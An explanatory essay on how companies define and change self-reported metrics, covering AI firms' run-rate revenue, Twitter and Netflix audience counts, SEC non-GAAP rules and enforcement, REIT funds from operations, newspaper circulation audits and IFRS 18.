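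Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period, of no fixed length, scaled up to a year. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) describes OpenAI's figure as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mix of income from active subscriptions and a year's usage projected from recent data. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini, whose article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) notes that companies may start from a quarter, a month or even a single day.

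This choice matters a lot for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 11.5 billion dollars, or 46 billion a year, but its run rate passed 65 billion in July. Both numbers can be correct if sales were rising quickly. Seasonal sales can also distort a run rate. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate of its advertising business at 3 billion dollars just after Cyber Monday, up from 2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A year's revenue would reach 3 billion only if every month were as good as the days around Cyber Monday.

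The largest discrepancy, however, was between two reports of OpenAI's run rate, and it came from a different choice. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29, 2026, that the run rate had grown more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter, to almost 70 billion dollars. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* reported a figure of nearly 50 billion dollars for the end of September. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, someone had adjusted the higher figure upwards to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

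Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider that keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which here would be $84. Profit is the same either way. GAAP allows both treatments, depending on whether the company is the principal, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivery, or an agent. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

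KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic pays partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and that such sales made up half its revenue last year. Recording those sales net of the partners' share would cut Anthropic's revenue by only about 8 percent, within the range of 6 to 10 percent that a source gave Axios. For OpenAI, including the partners' share supposedly added 20 billion dollars to 50 billion, or 40 percent. This would require partners to keep about 20 billion dollars a year from selling OpenAI's models, a far larger share of sales than Anthropic's partners keep, and no public breakdown confirms that they do.

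*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) gives another account of where the number came from. It cites a report in The Information that one investor estimated the figure after Friar said the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. The press had reported a run rate of just over 40 billion in August, and 40 billion plus 70 percent is 68 billion. If the investor calculated it that way, the result was simply a mistake, because Friar's growth rate started from June, not August. The August figure also included income from Microsoft's cloud customers that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

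OpenAI's quarterly revenue provides a rough check on the September run rate. If the run rate grew 70 percent from the end of June to reach 50 billion in September, it was about 29 billion at the end of June. That fits second-quarter revenue of 6.7 billion, or about 27 billion a year. A September figure of 70 billion would imply 41 billion in June, about 50 percent more than annualized second-quarter revenue. So 70 billion can't be right under OpenAI's own accounting, though this check doesn't rule it out under Anthropic's.

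It is unclear whether the higher figure came from OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. According to Dina, OpenAI did not dispute the figure when it first appeared. None of these reports gives the August number on the same basis as September's, so even the growth from 40 billion to 50 billion compares two different measures. OpenAI then told investors that it expected to reach 70 billion by the end of the year. Forlini reported that at the end of November the run rate was still about 50 billion.

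Twitter and Netflix announced their new definitions, but in this case two figures calculated on different bases circulated under the same name, and most readers had no reason to suspect it. The correction took only nine days because investors already had documents with a different figure.

### Do companies change measures when results worsen?

Researchers have studied KPIs much less than adjusted earnings. *Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings* (Givoly, Li, Lourie and Nekrasov, 2019) compared the KPIs that companies reported with analysts' forecasts of them. Share prices responded to KPI surprises even after allowing for surprises in earnings and revenue, so investors learn something from these figures. The response was weaker when a company didn't disclose how it calculated the KPI, or when it changed the calculation. Investors seem to discount such figures, which gives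 managers some reason to keep their definitions unchanged.

Studies of earnings announcements give more direct evidence on motive. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) found that companies stopped publishing forecasts of their quarterly earnings mainly because they were performing poorly. *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements* (Schrand and Walther, 2000) found that managers were more likely to remind investors of a one-off gain in the year-earlier quarter than of a one-off loss. Mentioning the gain lowers the year-earlier profit with which investors compare this year's. Managers have a similar opportunity with any figure that depends on a baseline.

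Neither study is about KPIs, and a company can abandon a forecast more easily than a record of what has already happened. When a company stops reporting a KPI, outside researchers also can't see its later values, so the cases in which managers had the most to hide are the hardest to study.

### Telling a justified change from a convenient one

When a company changes a metric that has been falling, the timing suggests that managers wanted to hide the decline but doesn't prove it. A decline can also lead managers to ask whether the metric still measures anything useful. Both motives may have applied to Twitter's monthly user count.

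When a company changes how it counts something, the most useful disclosure is the old and new figures for the same period. Suppose one Netflix hit had 40 million viewers in 2019 under the 70 percent rule and another had 50 million in 2020 under the two-minute rule. The new rule raised counts by 35 percent on average, so dividing 50 million by 1.35 gives an estimate of 37 million under the old rule. The second hit was therefore probably slightly less popular than the first. Without the 35 percent figure, readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the new way of counting.

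An overlap of one quarter is enough to show the difference in level, but a difference in trend needs a longer one. A company that has good reasons for a change can recalculate a few years of history and keep publishing the old figure for another year, at little cost if it already collects the data. The SEC's 2020 guidance on metrics points in the same direction. The four changes compare as follows:

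| Change | Old figure at the time | Old and new for the same period | Earlier periods recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: monthly to daily users | Falling | Yes, for two quarters | At least one year |
| Netflix: 70 percent to two minutes | Varied by title | Average difference only | Not title by title |
| Netflix: end of quarterly subscriber counts | Rising | No direct replacement | Not applicable |
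| OpenAI: net to gross partner sales | Rising | Only after press reports conflicted | No |

Twitter disclosed its change best, even though that change was the most convenient. Its readers could judge the switch and discount it, which readers of the 70 billion figure could not do. Full disclosure limits the damage from an unjustified change, but it doesn't make the change justified.

The stated reason is also worth checking. A real reason usually applies in other periods and rules out some flattering choices. Netflix's argument for dividing hours by running time passes this test, because the division reduces the apparent popularity of its own longest titles as well as everyone else's. Its argument for the two-minute rule is weaker, because varied running times didn't require such a low threshold.

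Overlapping figures still come from the company, and a company can count wrongly under its own definition for years, as Twitter did with linked accounts. But readers can see what a company does when the replacement metric also becomes unflattering. Netflix called viewing time its best indicator in 2024 and 2025. After viewing time grew about 2 percent, Netflix halved the number of reports and gave more attention to a metric that only it can calculate.

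## What does Regulation G require, and did it change what companies report?

Twitter and Netflix could change their audience figures freely because nothing tied those figures to an audited number. Companies had almost the same freedom with adjusted earnings until 2003, when Regulation G tied those earnings to a GAAP figure. Researchers who compared reports from before and after the rule mostly found an improvement. But the rule may have caused only part of that improvement, and some managers seem to have found a way around it.

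### From a warning to a rule

In December 2001 the SEC reminded companies that the laws against securities fraud also applied to adjusted figures in earnings releases, as Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC's Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics* recounts. Six weeks later the SEC began proceedings against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over misleading statements in a release that highlighted adjusted figures. *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) reports that the company's abnormal return that day was roughly −10 percent.

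Congress went further in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, emergency legislation passed after several large corporate scandals. Section 401(b) directed the SEC to write rules on non-GAAP measures. The SEC adopted the rules in January 2003, and they took effect on March 28.

Regulation G applies whenever a public company releases material information that includes a non-GAAP measure. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) requires the company to also present the most directly comparable GAAP measure and a numerical reconciliation of the two. The company may not release the measure if the measure and the information around it contain an untrue statement of a material fact, or omit a material fact that readers need in order not to be misled. These duties also cover speech. If a chief executive mentions adjusted profit on a conference call, the company can post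 the reconciliation on its website and tell listeners where to find it.

Companies have more latitude with forecasts. A company that expects an adjusted profit of 8 million dollars next year may not know what restructuring will cost by then. It must reconcile the forecast numerically only as far as it can without unreasonable effort, and must identify any missing information and its probable significance.

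The SEC estimated that compliance would take only half an hour per disclosure, and thought a junior accountant would prepare the reconciliation. That was plausible because a company calculates a non-GAAP measure by adjusting a GAAP figure, so it already knows what it has added or removed.

Regulation G doesn't define adjusted earnings or limit the size of the exclusions. The invented software company with a GAAP loss of $10 million could still announce an adjusted profit of $7 million, as long as it published the table and the result didn't mislead.

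### Stricter rules for filed reports

The SEC added stricter conditions, in Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, for the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with it. The GAAP figure must be at least as prominent as the adjusted one, and managers must explain why the adjusted figure is useful to investors. The SEC said it did not want boilerplate explanations. Item 10(e) also sets the two-year limit on calling a charge non-recurring and bans giving adjusted figures names that readers could confuse with GAAP ones.

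The SEC had proposed to apply all of this to earnings releases by making companies file them. Commenters objected that the greater legal liability might lead companies to publish less. The SEC instead required companies to "furnish" their releases, which carries less liability and fewer conditions. The rules on prominence and explanation apply to a furnished release, but the ban on calling a recurring charge non-recurring does not. This gap matters because share prices respond to the release, often well before the full report appears.

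The SEC also dropped a proposed ban on non-GAAP earnings per share in filings, after commenters argued that investors would lose useful information. Adjusted earnings per share later became the figure researchers study most.

### What the staff loosened and tightened

SEC staff publish their reading of these rules as non-binding questions and answers, and they issued a new set in January 2010. *The Economic Impact of SEC Staff Interpretations on Non-GAAP Reporting*, a conference paper, describes the new set as relaxing enforcement. In one answer, the staff said a company could publish a non-GAAP measure that its managers didn't use to run the business. In another, they allowed a company to disclose an adjusted profit figure from an important loan agreement even if the figure left out cash costs that Item 10(e) normally forbids companies to exclude.

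The staff tightened their position in May 2016. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2016) marked up the new text against the 2011 version. The staff's warnings about excluding normal operating expenses, and about excluding charges but not gains, date from this update. They also warned that a measure could mislead if it excludes a type of charge that the company did not exclude the year before, unless the company discloses and explains the change. If the change is large, the company may also have to recalculate its earlier figures. Ashby and colleagues found that fewer companies published adjusted earnings per share after this update.

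The staff's next major revision, in December 2022, dealt with problems that a reconciliation can't solve. The 2016 text gave little help in deciding which expenses are normal. A comparison of the two versions by Troutman Pepper, another law firm, shows that the staff added factors to consider, including how an adjustment relates to the company's operations. The staff also objected to adjustments that replace GAAP's accounting method with the company's own. For example, a software company might count a year's subscription as revenue on the day it sends the bill, when GAAP spreads the revenue over the year.

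The staff also gives the example of a company that counts sales in full when GAAP allows it to count only its own share. The $70 billion run rate reported for OpenAI seems to have involved this kind of adjustment, although OpenAI is a private company.

The 2022 text also lists ways of making an adjusted figure too prominent, such as placing it before the GAAP figure, printing it in bold, or calling it a record without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result. Allee and colleagues' results on less sophisticated investors support the concern about placing the adjusted figure first.

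The biggest change in principle was that disclosure would no longer always keep a figure from being misleading. According to Kolev and colleagues, the SEC said in its 2001 warning that a non-GAAP figure would not be misleading if the company explained in plain English how it departed from GAAP and by how much. In 2022, the SEC staff said that some measures could be so misleading that even "extensive, detailed disclosure" about each adjustment would not fix them. As of June 2026, the SEC's page of interpretations listed its last update as December 13, 2022.

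### Lighter guidance for KPIs

Regulation G doesn't cover user counts and similar figures, but the SEC addressed them in January 2020. Its *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020) says the SEC would generally expect a company that includes a key performance indicator (KPI) in its management commentary to define it clearly and explain how the company calculates it, why it is useful to investors, and how managers use it. If the KPI depends on estimates or assumptions, the company should consider whether readers need to know them. The SEC's test for changes of method, described earlier, comes from the same document.

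The SEC also said that a published KPI should not differ materially from the one managers use to run the company. This is stricter than the staff's position on non-GAAP measures, which a company may publish even if its managers don't use them.

The requirements compare as follows:

| | Any public statement | Earnings release | Filed report | KPI in management commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest GAAP figure and reconciliation | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
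| GAAP figure at least as prominent | Not required | Required | Required | Not applicable |
| Explanation of why the figure is useful | Not required | Required | Required | Expected |
| Limits on the label "non-recurring" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Must not mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three columns are about non-GAAP measures. A company with a clear KPI definition can still count wrongly, so in 2020 the SEC told companies to consider whether they had effective controls over important KPIs. Twitter still overcounted linked accounts for nearly two years afterward. Whatever its legal reach, the 2020 guidance is a more relevant model for AI speedup figures than Regulation G.

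### Did companies report less and exclude better?

Marques's dissertation, *SEC interventions and the frequency and usefulness of non-GAAP financial measures* (2006), examined the earnings releases of 361 S&P 500 companies from 2001 to 2003. It treats each year as a separate period: 2001 before the SEC's warning, 2002 between the warning and Regulation G, and 2003 under the rule. After controlling for other reasons to publish non-GAAP measures, Marques found that companies disclosed them significantly less often after the SEC intervened.

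Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, covered many more companies by using earnings from the I/B/E/S database instead of managers' own figures. They found modest declines in how often companies excluded items and in how often disclosed earnings reached analysts' forecasts. The exclusions also became smaller. Share prices responded less to the gap between disclosed earnings and forecasts. This result is harder to interpret, but it may mean that investors lost some useful adjusted figures along with the misleading ones.

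A fall in frequency is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked. Yi (2006) wrote a dissertation on this question, *Has Regulation G Improved the Information Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings Disclosures?* According to Kolev and colleagues, Yi's later work found from press releases that the disclosures did improve.

Kolev and colleagues tested the quality of exclusions by measuring how well excluded costs predict operating earnings over the next four quarters, as Ashby and colleagues later did. Their main sample has 104,954 firm-quarters from the second quarter of 1998 to the third quarter of 2004, split into two equal periods at mid-2001. Like Heflin and Hsu, they used I/B/E/S earnings. They controlled for non-GAAP earnings and several company characteristics. Each dollar of excluded cost was associated with 55 cents of further expenses in the following year before mid-2001, and 24 cents afterwards.

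They also identified 28 companies that often published adjusted earnings before mid-2001 but never did afterwards. In the earlier period, each dollar these companies excluded was associated with $1.71 of expenses over the next year, compared with 41 cents at other companies. The companies that stopped had therefore been excluding costs that recurred heavily, which is consistent with the SEC's scrutiny having discouraged the worst offenders.

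Kolev and colleagues then compared one press release from each of these companies with one from a similar company. Where the releases contained adjusted earnings, the researchers could reconcile them to GAAP for 55 percent of the companies that later stopped and 71 percent of the others. The companies that later stopped were also more likely to exclude amortisation (20 percent against 4.8 percent). Each group had about 20 releases, however, so the amortisation difference is four companies against one.

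### Was it the rule, or the end of the boom?

Regulation G applied to almost every US public company at once, which left researchers without a good comparison group. By then, technology shares had collapsed, accounting scandals had made investors suspicious, and Sarbanes-Oxley was changing much else about financial reporting. Two professional bodies had also issued their own guidelines for adjusted figures in April 2001. Kolev and colleagues start their later period about 21 months before Regulation G took effect, so at best they measure the effect of the whole period of scrutiny. They report that moving the cut-off doesn't change the results much, but that check can't separate influences that all arrived within two years.

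GAAP was also changing. Black, Christensen and colleagues, in *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings*, describe two new accounting standards that affected what companies could exclude. From 2002, companies no longer charged part of their goodwill (the premium paid for an acquired business) against profit every year. A company that had always excluded this charge had one fewer recurring exclusion, even if its managers were no more careful. Kolev and colleagues checked whether this explained their result for the 28 companies and concluded that it did not.

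The standard on stock pay had the opposite effect. Until 2005, companies could report the cost of stock pay in a footnote and leave it out of GAAP profit, so they had no need to exclude it from their non-GAAP figures. Once the cost reduced GAAP profit, more companies began to exclude it.

The most serious problem is in Kolev and colleagues' own results. They repeated the main test on 2,126 companies with data for at least 22 of the 26 quarters. For these companies, the expenses associated with a dollar of exclusions fell only from 29 cents to 22 cents, and the change was not statistically significant. Companies that entered or left the data must therefore account for much of the improvement in the full sample. Many young technology companies disappeared in those years, and their departure would have raised average quality even without the SEC's rules. But the established companies excluded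 fewer recurring costs from the start, so they had less room to improve.

Zhang and Zheng, in *The valuation impact of reconciling pro forma earnings to GAAP earnings*, come closer to isolating the effect of the reconciliation requirement. They found that before Regulation G, investors mispriced adjusted earnings only at companies with poor reconciliations. They found no mispricing after the rule took effect, and the reduction occurred at companies whose reconciliations had improved. Greater investor caution after the crash would not explain that pattern as well. But the companies with poor reconciliations may also have been the more speculative ones, whose shares the crash affected most.

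The reconciliation probably helped investors interpret adjusted earnings correctly. The rule affected managers' choices less than the fall from 55 cents to 24 cents suggests.

The decline in adjusted figures was also short-lived. Black and colleagues note that these figures have become significantly more common since 2003, and by 2020 almost every S&P 500 company published at least one non-GAAP measure. Managers may have stayed somewhat more careful. Companies were less likely than before Sarbanes-Oxley to exclude recurring costs that analysts left in, and there was some evidence that they less often used exclusions to meet a forecast they had missed under the analysts' definition. But they became more likely to exclude interest, tax and stock-based pay.

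The improvement in quality doesn't seem to have lasted either. Ashby and colleagues found a figure of 64 cents per dollar excluded for 2013 to 2023, more than Kolev and colleagues found for the period before the SEC intervened. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the studies use different data and the 2005 standard on stock pay created a large recurring cost that companies could exclude. Still, companies have been able to exclude more recurring costs while publishing a reconciliation every quarter.

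### Ordinary costs under a special label

Regulation G made it easier to see which lines a company had excluded, and this gave managers a reason to change what went into those lines. Financial databases distinguish special items, which companies present as unusual or non-recurring, from other exclusions such as amortisation. An investor will be more suspicious of "marketing costs" in a reconciliation than of "restructuring costs".

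The invented software company excluded 5 million dollars of restructuring costs. Suppose it also paid 2 million in severance to staff who left in the normal course of business. If it records that severance as restructuring, the reconciliation shows 7 million on that line, and the adjusted profit rises from 7 million to 9 million. The GAAP loss is still 10 million. The table still adds up, so a reader can't tell that ordinary severance was recorded as restructuring.

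Kolev and colleagues found signs of this. After mid-2001, other exclusions improved, as the expenses that followed each dollar of them fell from $1.73 to $1.07, but special items got worse. Before mid-2001, a dollar of special charges was followed by 56 cents more operating earnings over the next year, perhaps because restructuring reduces later costs. Afterwards, it was followed by only 27 cents more. With different control variables, the result changed from 3 cents more to 20 cents less. The worsening in special items was also significant among the companies with nearly complete data, while the overall improvement was not.

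A recession could have caused some of this decline, if companies restructured to survive and later gained less from doing so. But the researchers also found that special items were of lower quality at companies that had switched to them from other exclusions, as one would expect if managers were relabelling ordinary costs.

The rule also has no effect on a company that publishes no adjusted figure. If a company reports only its GAAP profit, it has nothing to reconcile, even when a one-off gain has inflated that profit. The rule was already in force when Curtis and colleagues found many opaque releases about such gains.

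### How the SEC enforces the rules

The SEC usually starts with a comment letter. Its staff review a company's reports and write to ask, for example, why it excluded a particular cost. The company then either defends the figure or agrees to change it in future. BDO's *SEC Updates Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations on Non-GAAP Financial Measures* says non-GAAP measures have consistently been among the most frequent topics of these letters. A letter is an easy way to correct a badly placed or labelled figure, but it is less suited to finding a misclassified cost, because the staff start from the same published reconciliation as everyone else.

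DXC Technology, an IT services company formed by a merger in 2017, used one line of its reconciliation to exclude what it called transaction, separation and integration-related costs. It described these as costs of planning, financing and advice connected with the merger, other acquisitions and the separation of one of its businesses. The SEC investigated and found that the line also contained ordinary expenses (*In the Matter of DXC Technology Company*, 2023).

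One was the cost of moving a data centre, for which DXC excluded more than 38 million dollars over six quarters. The landlord had told one of the merging companies before the merger that it would not renew the lease, so the move would have been necessary anyway. DXC also excluded the cost of complying with a new accounting standard and part of a legal settlement with a former executive. The SEC found that these errors had overstated adjusted net income in three quarters:

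| DXC fiscal quarter | Reported adjusted net income | Minimum overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, 2019 | $573 million | $29 million |
| Fourth quarter, 2019 | $589 million | $30 million |
| First quarter, 2020 | $472 million | $24 million |

The overstatement was at least 5 percent in each quarter, which could easily determine whether a company meets a forecast. The SEC found negligence, not a plan to deceive. Business units proposed the exclusions, and the finance department approved them without always recording why. It then sent the controller's staff a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of items. Each group assumed the other was checking the exclusions properly. An assistant controller repeatedly asked for evidence and did not get it, and DXC published the figures anyway. The company had circulated drafts of a policy on non-GAAP measures but never adopted one.

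The SEC (2023) announced that DXC had agreed to pay 8 million dollars and to create such a policy, without admitting or denying the findings. The order came more than three years after the last quarter in question. The case required internal emails, contracts and cost records, which investors could not have seen.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor of a company like DXC tests the GAAP profit that the reconciliation starts from and the costs behind it. If the company had invented or omitted a cost, the audit might well have found the error. But moving a real cost from one category to another leaves net income the same. Special items are audited, but Kolev and colleagues point out that deciding which costs belong there is very subjective. They cite research showing that auditors who detect such a shift are less likely to insist on a correction when it doesn't affect net income.

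DXC's assistant controller made a similar distinction in an internal certification and wrote that the missing evidence "would not impact GAAP numbers". That was correct, and it helps explain why a company with an audit and a finance department left the problem unresolved for several quarters.

Item 10(e) bars companies from putting non-GAAP measures in the financial statements or the notes, as the Center for Audit Quality also states. The ban stops an adjusted profit from looking like a GAAP one, but it also helps keep the adjusted total unaudited, because the auditor examines the statements and notes most closely.

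## When does a self-defined measure become a common standard?

Regulation G made companies show how they got from GAAP profit to adjusted profit, but each company still wrote its own definition. A few measures that began as self-defined now have rules that no single company can change. A trade body set the rules for US property companies, and advertisers largely set them for newspapers. Accounting standard-setters are now attempting something similar but narrower for companies in general.

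### How property companies agreed on a formula

A real estate investment trust (REIT) owns property, rents it out and pays most of its income to shareholders. GAAP makes it charge part of the cost of each building against profit every year, even if the building's market value is rising. Nareit (2018), the REITs' trade body, considers this depreciation artificial. In 1991, after consulting its members, accounting firms and users of REIT accounts, it introduced funds from operations (FFO) as a supplement to net income. The current formula is:

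FFO = GAAP net income
+ depreciation and amortisation of real estate
+ impairment write-downs of certain real estate
− gains (or + losses) on sales of certain real estate
− gains (or + losses) from changes in control

An impairment write-down is a charge for a property that has lost value. A REIT can record a gain from a change in control when it buys enough of a jointly owned property to take it over.

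The looser 1991 definition of FFO added back depreciation and amortisation without specifying on which assets, and REITs' lists of add-backs came to vary widely. Nareit clarified the definition in 1995, 1999 and 2002. A REIT should not add back depreciation on its office furniture, for example, because the furniture wears out as fast as any other company's. The 1999 clarification kept non-recurring events in FFO, so a REIT can't raise the figure by excluding the cost of a lawsuit as non-recurring.

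A REIT can still choose whether to include gains on assets incidental to its main business, such as shares it owns, as long as it discloses its choice. Nareit also calls its recommendations guidelines and does not penalize REITs that ignore them.

The SEC gave the definition more force. Deloitte's *4.12 Presentation of Funds From Operations* explains that SEC staff accept FFO as Nareit defined it on May 17, 2016, including on a per-share basis. A REIT that departs from that definition has to satisfy Item 10(e), the stricter rule for filed reports. Because the staff named a date, Nareit can't assume that the SEC will accept a looser formula later.

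### "Core" and "adjusted" versions

Many REITs publish their own variations as well. An invented REIT might report:

| Line | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| GAAP net income | 20 |
| Depreciation and amortisation of real estate | +50 |
| Write-down of a shopping centre | +5 |
| Gain on selling an office building | −15 |
| Nareit FFO | 60 |
| Pay in company stock | +3 |
| Cost of an abandoned acquisition | +4 |
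| "Core" FFO | 67 |
| Capital spending on existing buildings | −12 |
| Rent recorded but not yet received | −2 |
| "Adjusted" FFO | 53 |

Any REIT with these accounts that followed Nareit's definition would report 60. This company chose the lines below that itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Frequently Asked Questions About Real Estate Investment Trusts*, lists adjustments like these and notes that REITs differ in how they label the adjusted figures and what they include in them. Some adjusted versions had as many as 20 reconciling items, according to Audit Analytics' *REITs Non-GAAP Measurements Face SEC Scrutiny* (2015).

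The extra versions don't always make the company look better. In this example, adjusted FFO is lower than Nareit FFO because it deducts capital spending, which an investor would want to know about when judging whether the REIT can afford its dividend. FFO was never meant to measure whether a REIT can afford its dividend, and Nareit has not defined an adjusted version for that purpose because it sees too little agreement among companies and investors on how to define it.

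### Did REITs keep to the definition?

By Nareit's own count, more than 90 percent of its members used its definition in their 2011 accounts (Nareit, 2012). Nareit's *2015 Year End Reporting Reminders* (2016) reports over 95 percent of listed equity REITs (those that own property rather than mortgages), based on a 2014 review. In both reviews, about half of the companies also reported a modified version. The standard therefore gave investors a common figure to compare with the custom ones but did not replace them. Nareit asked companies to reconcile the two.

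*CEO Bonus*, an academic working paper by Liu and Tsang (2013), compares the FFO reported by 119 equity REITs from 2006 to 2011 with Nareit FFO rebuilt from their accounts. Reported FFO was higher by an average of 43 cents per share, or 23 percent of the rebuilt average of $1.89, although 74 percent of the sample explicitly said they followed Nareit's definition.

The gap was larger where the chief executive's bonus was larger, and most of these companies tied the bonus to FFO. The link between the gap and bonus size was not statistically significantly different among companies that said they followed Nareit. It disappeared among companies that disclosed the FFO target for the bonus or FFO's weight in it.

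I would not read the whole 23 percent as manipulation.

In line with Nareit's 2003 advice, the researchers did not add back impairment write-downs, but the current formula adds them back. A REIT that added back a write-down during the property crash therefore counts as deviating in this study, though it would comply today. The study's counts and Nareit's could also both be right if the researchers' database recorded the modified version for some companies.

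*Reliability and transparency of non-GAAP disclosures by real estate investment trusts (REITs)* (Baik, Billings and Morton, 2008) provides better evidence that the definition changed behaviour. After the industry began discouraging manipulation, REITs met or beat analysts' FFO forecasts less often, and FFO became more informative to investors, particularly at companies that reconciled it with GAAP. Nareit's guidance applied to only one industry, unlike the SEC's Regulation G, so the researchers could use other industries to check whether the SEC had caused the change. They concluded that the guidance had reduced opportunistic reporting.

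A common definition also makes departures easier to challenge. Audit Analytics quotes a letter in which SEC staff asked a REIT whether its adjustment for a gain on an insurance settlement complied with Nareit's definition. The staff can't ask that about an ordinary company's adjusted profit, because there is no outside definition to compare it with.

### Who counted the newspapers?

Newspapers charged advertisers largely according to circulation, which publishers counted themselves for decades. According to *Time*, the first attempt at an impartial audit was probably in 1847, when the *New York Tribune* challenged the *New York Herald*. In the 1860s an advertising agent, George Rowell, began publishing a directory of circulation claims. *Accountability for the World of Media, from 1914 to 2014 and Beyond* (Lavery, 2014), a history by the president of the organisation that now audits such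 claims, reports that nobody verified them and they remained chaotic.

Large advertisers had the most to lose from inaccurate circulation figures. The Billboard's *Association of American Advertisers Meet* (1900) reports that a group of them met in New York in January 1898 to discuss how to get circulation audited. The association they formed made accurate measurement of circulation one of its aims.

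The government helped too. Kielbowicz's history of postal rules describes a 1912 law, upheld by the Supreme Court after publishers challenged it, that required daily newspapers to swear twice a year to their average paid circulation. The Post Office already had a lot of experience deciding who counted as a subscriber, because only publications with a legitimate subscriber list qualified for cheap postage. It refused to count people who were too far behind on their payments, and it treated a discount of half or more as a nominal price. When it surveyed the people on one publication's list, only 52 percent considered themselves subscribers.

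Even a sworn circulation figure still came from the publisher. In 1913 two advertisers' groups each organised a bureau to have a third party check the figures, and the two bureaus merged on May 20, 1914, as the Audit Bureau of Circulations. Lavery puts the founding membership at 600 advertisers, agencies and publishers, rising to 1,000 within a year. Publishers had reason to join because membership showed advertisers that they were serious about accurate figures, as James Madison University Libraries' *About the ABC Data* explains. Otherwise, publishers with honest figures would have lost business to rivals that exaggerated.

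*Hyping the Numbers* (Morton, 2004) describes how the audit worked. Publishers submitted their own figures every six months. An auditor then visited and compared them with pressroom reports and newsprint invoices, because a newspaper can't sell more copies than it had paper to print. The auditor also checked how many unsold copies came back, and the bureau interviewed a random sample of subscribers to confirm that they had paid.

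Publishers could still overstate their circulation. Slate's *Ghost Readers* (2004) reports that *Newsday* inflated its weekday circulation by 7 percent and its Sunday circulation by 10 percent, and that the Spanish-language daily *Hoy* inflated its circulation by 19 percent. The cheating apparently involved unsold copies, which newsprint invoices do little to reveal because they show only how many copies a newspaper could have printed. Morton notes that the bureau's audit uncovered the inflation at both papers, and could recall no more than half a dozen such cases in over 30 years. The bureau then tightened its rules, for instance by requiring separate reports for each day of the week, according to Editor & Publisher's *Onward ABC Soldiers*.

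The move to digital news damaged the standard more than fraud had. Many of the largest publishers leave their digital circulation out of the audited reports, so an accurate audited number can still omit most of a newspaper's readers. Press Gazette found that the bureau's successor, the Alliance for Audited Media, listed the *New York Times* with 660 digital copies when it had nearly 11 million digital subscribers.

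### What IFRS 18 puts in the audited notes

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States require listed companies to follow. Its new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2027. Unlike the US rules, it requires companies to include some self-defined profit measures in the notes to their financial statements.

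Disclosure Hub's *Management-defined performance measures* (2026) summarises the definition of a management-defined performance measure: a subtotal of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its financial statements to give management's view of an aspect of the whole company's financial performance. Subtotals that the accounting rules already specify don't count. Adjusted operating profit in a press release would normally qualify.

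The company must put all its disclosures about these measures in a single note. For each measure, it must explain what the measure shows, why management finds it useful and how the company calculates it. The note must also reconcile the measure to the closest subtotal under the accounting rules and give the tax effect of each adjustment. If the company changes, adds or drops a measure, it must explain why and restate the previous year's figures where practicable. A comparable rule for audience figures would have required Netflix to do much the same.

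RSM UK's *IFRS 18 understanding management defined performance measures* confirms that the statutory audit covers these disclosures. In a case like DXC's, the line with the mislabelled costs would be in an audited note, and the auditor would have to consider whether it was materially wrong.

IFRS 18 defines operating profit, which gives readers a common starting point, but it doesn't define adjusted profit. Two competitors can still exclude different costs from adjusted profit, and each must warn readers that its measure may not be comparable with others of the same name. The IASB's project summary, *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (IFRS Foundation, 2024), presents the new disclosures as a way to increase discipline and transparency.

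Many familiar figures fall outside the definition. RSM UK lists free cash flow, return on equity and net debt, and IFRScommunity's *Identification of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)* adds assets under management and all non-financial measures. User counts are therefore excluded, even when a company publishes them prominently. Adjusted revenue on its own is also excluded because it contains no expenses, so a run rate like OpenAI's would not qualify either. The IASB has tentatively decided to propose similar rules for some cash flow measures, but those measures still start from accounting records.

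### The US consultation on KPIs

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, has considered going further. Deloitte recounts that in a 2021 consultation, some investors wanted GAAP definitions of common performance indicators as a starting point for comparison. Some companies replied that managers were best placed to choose their own. FASB put the subject on its research agenda but did not start writing a standard.

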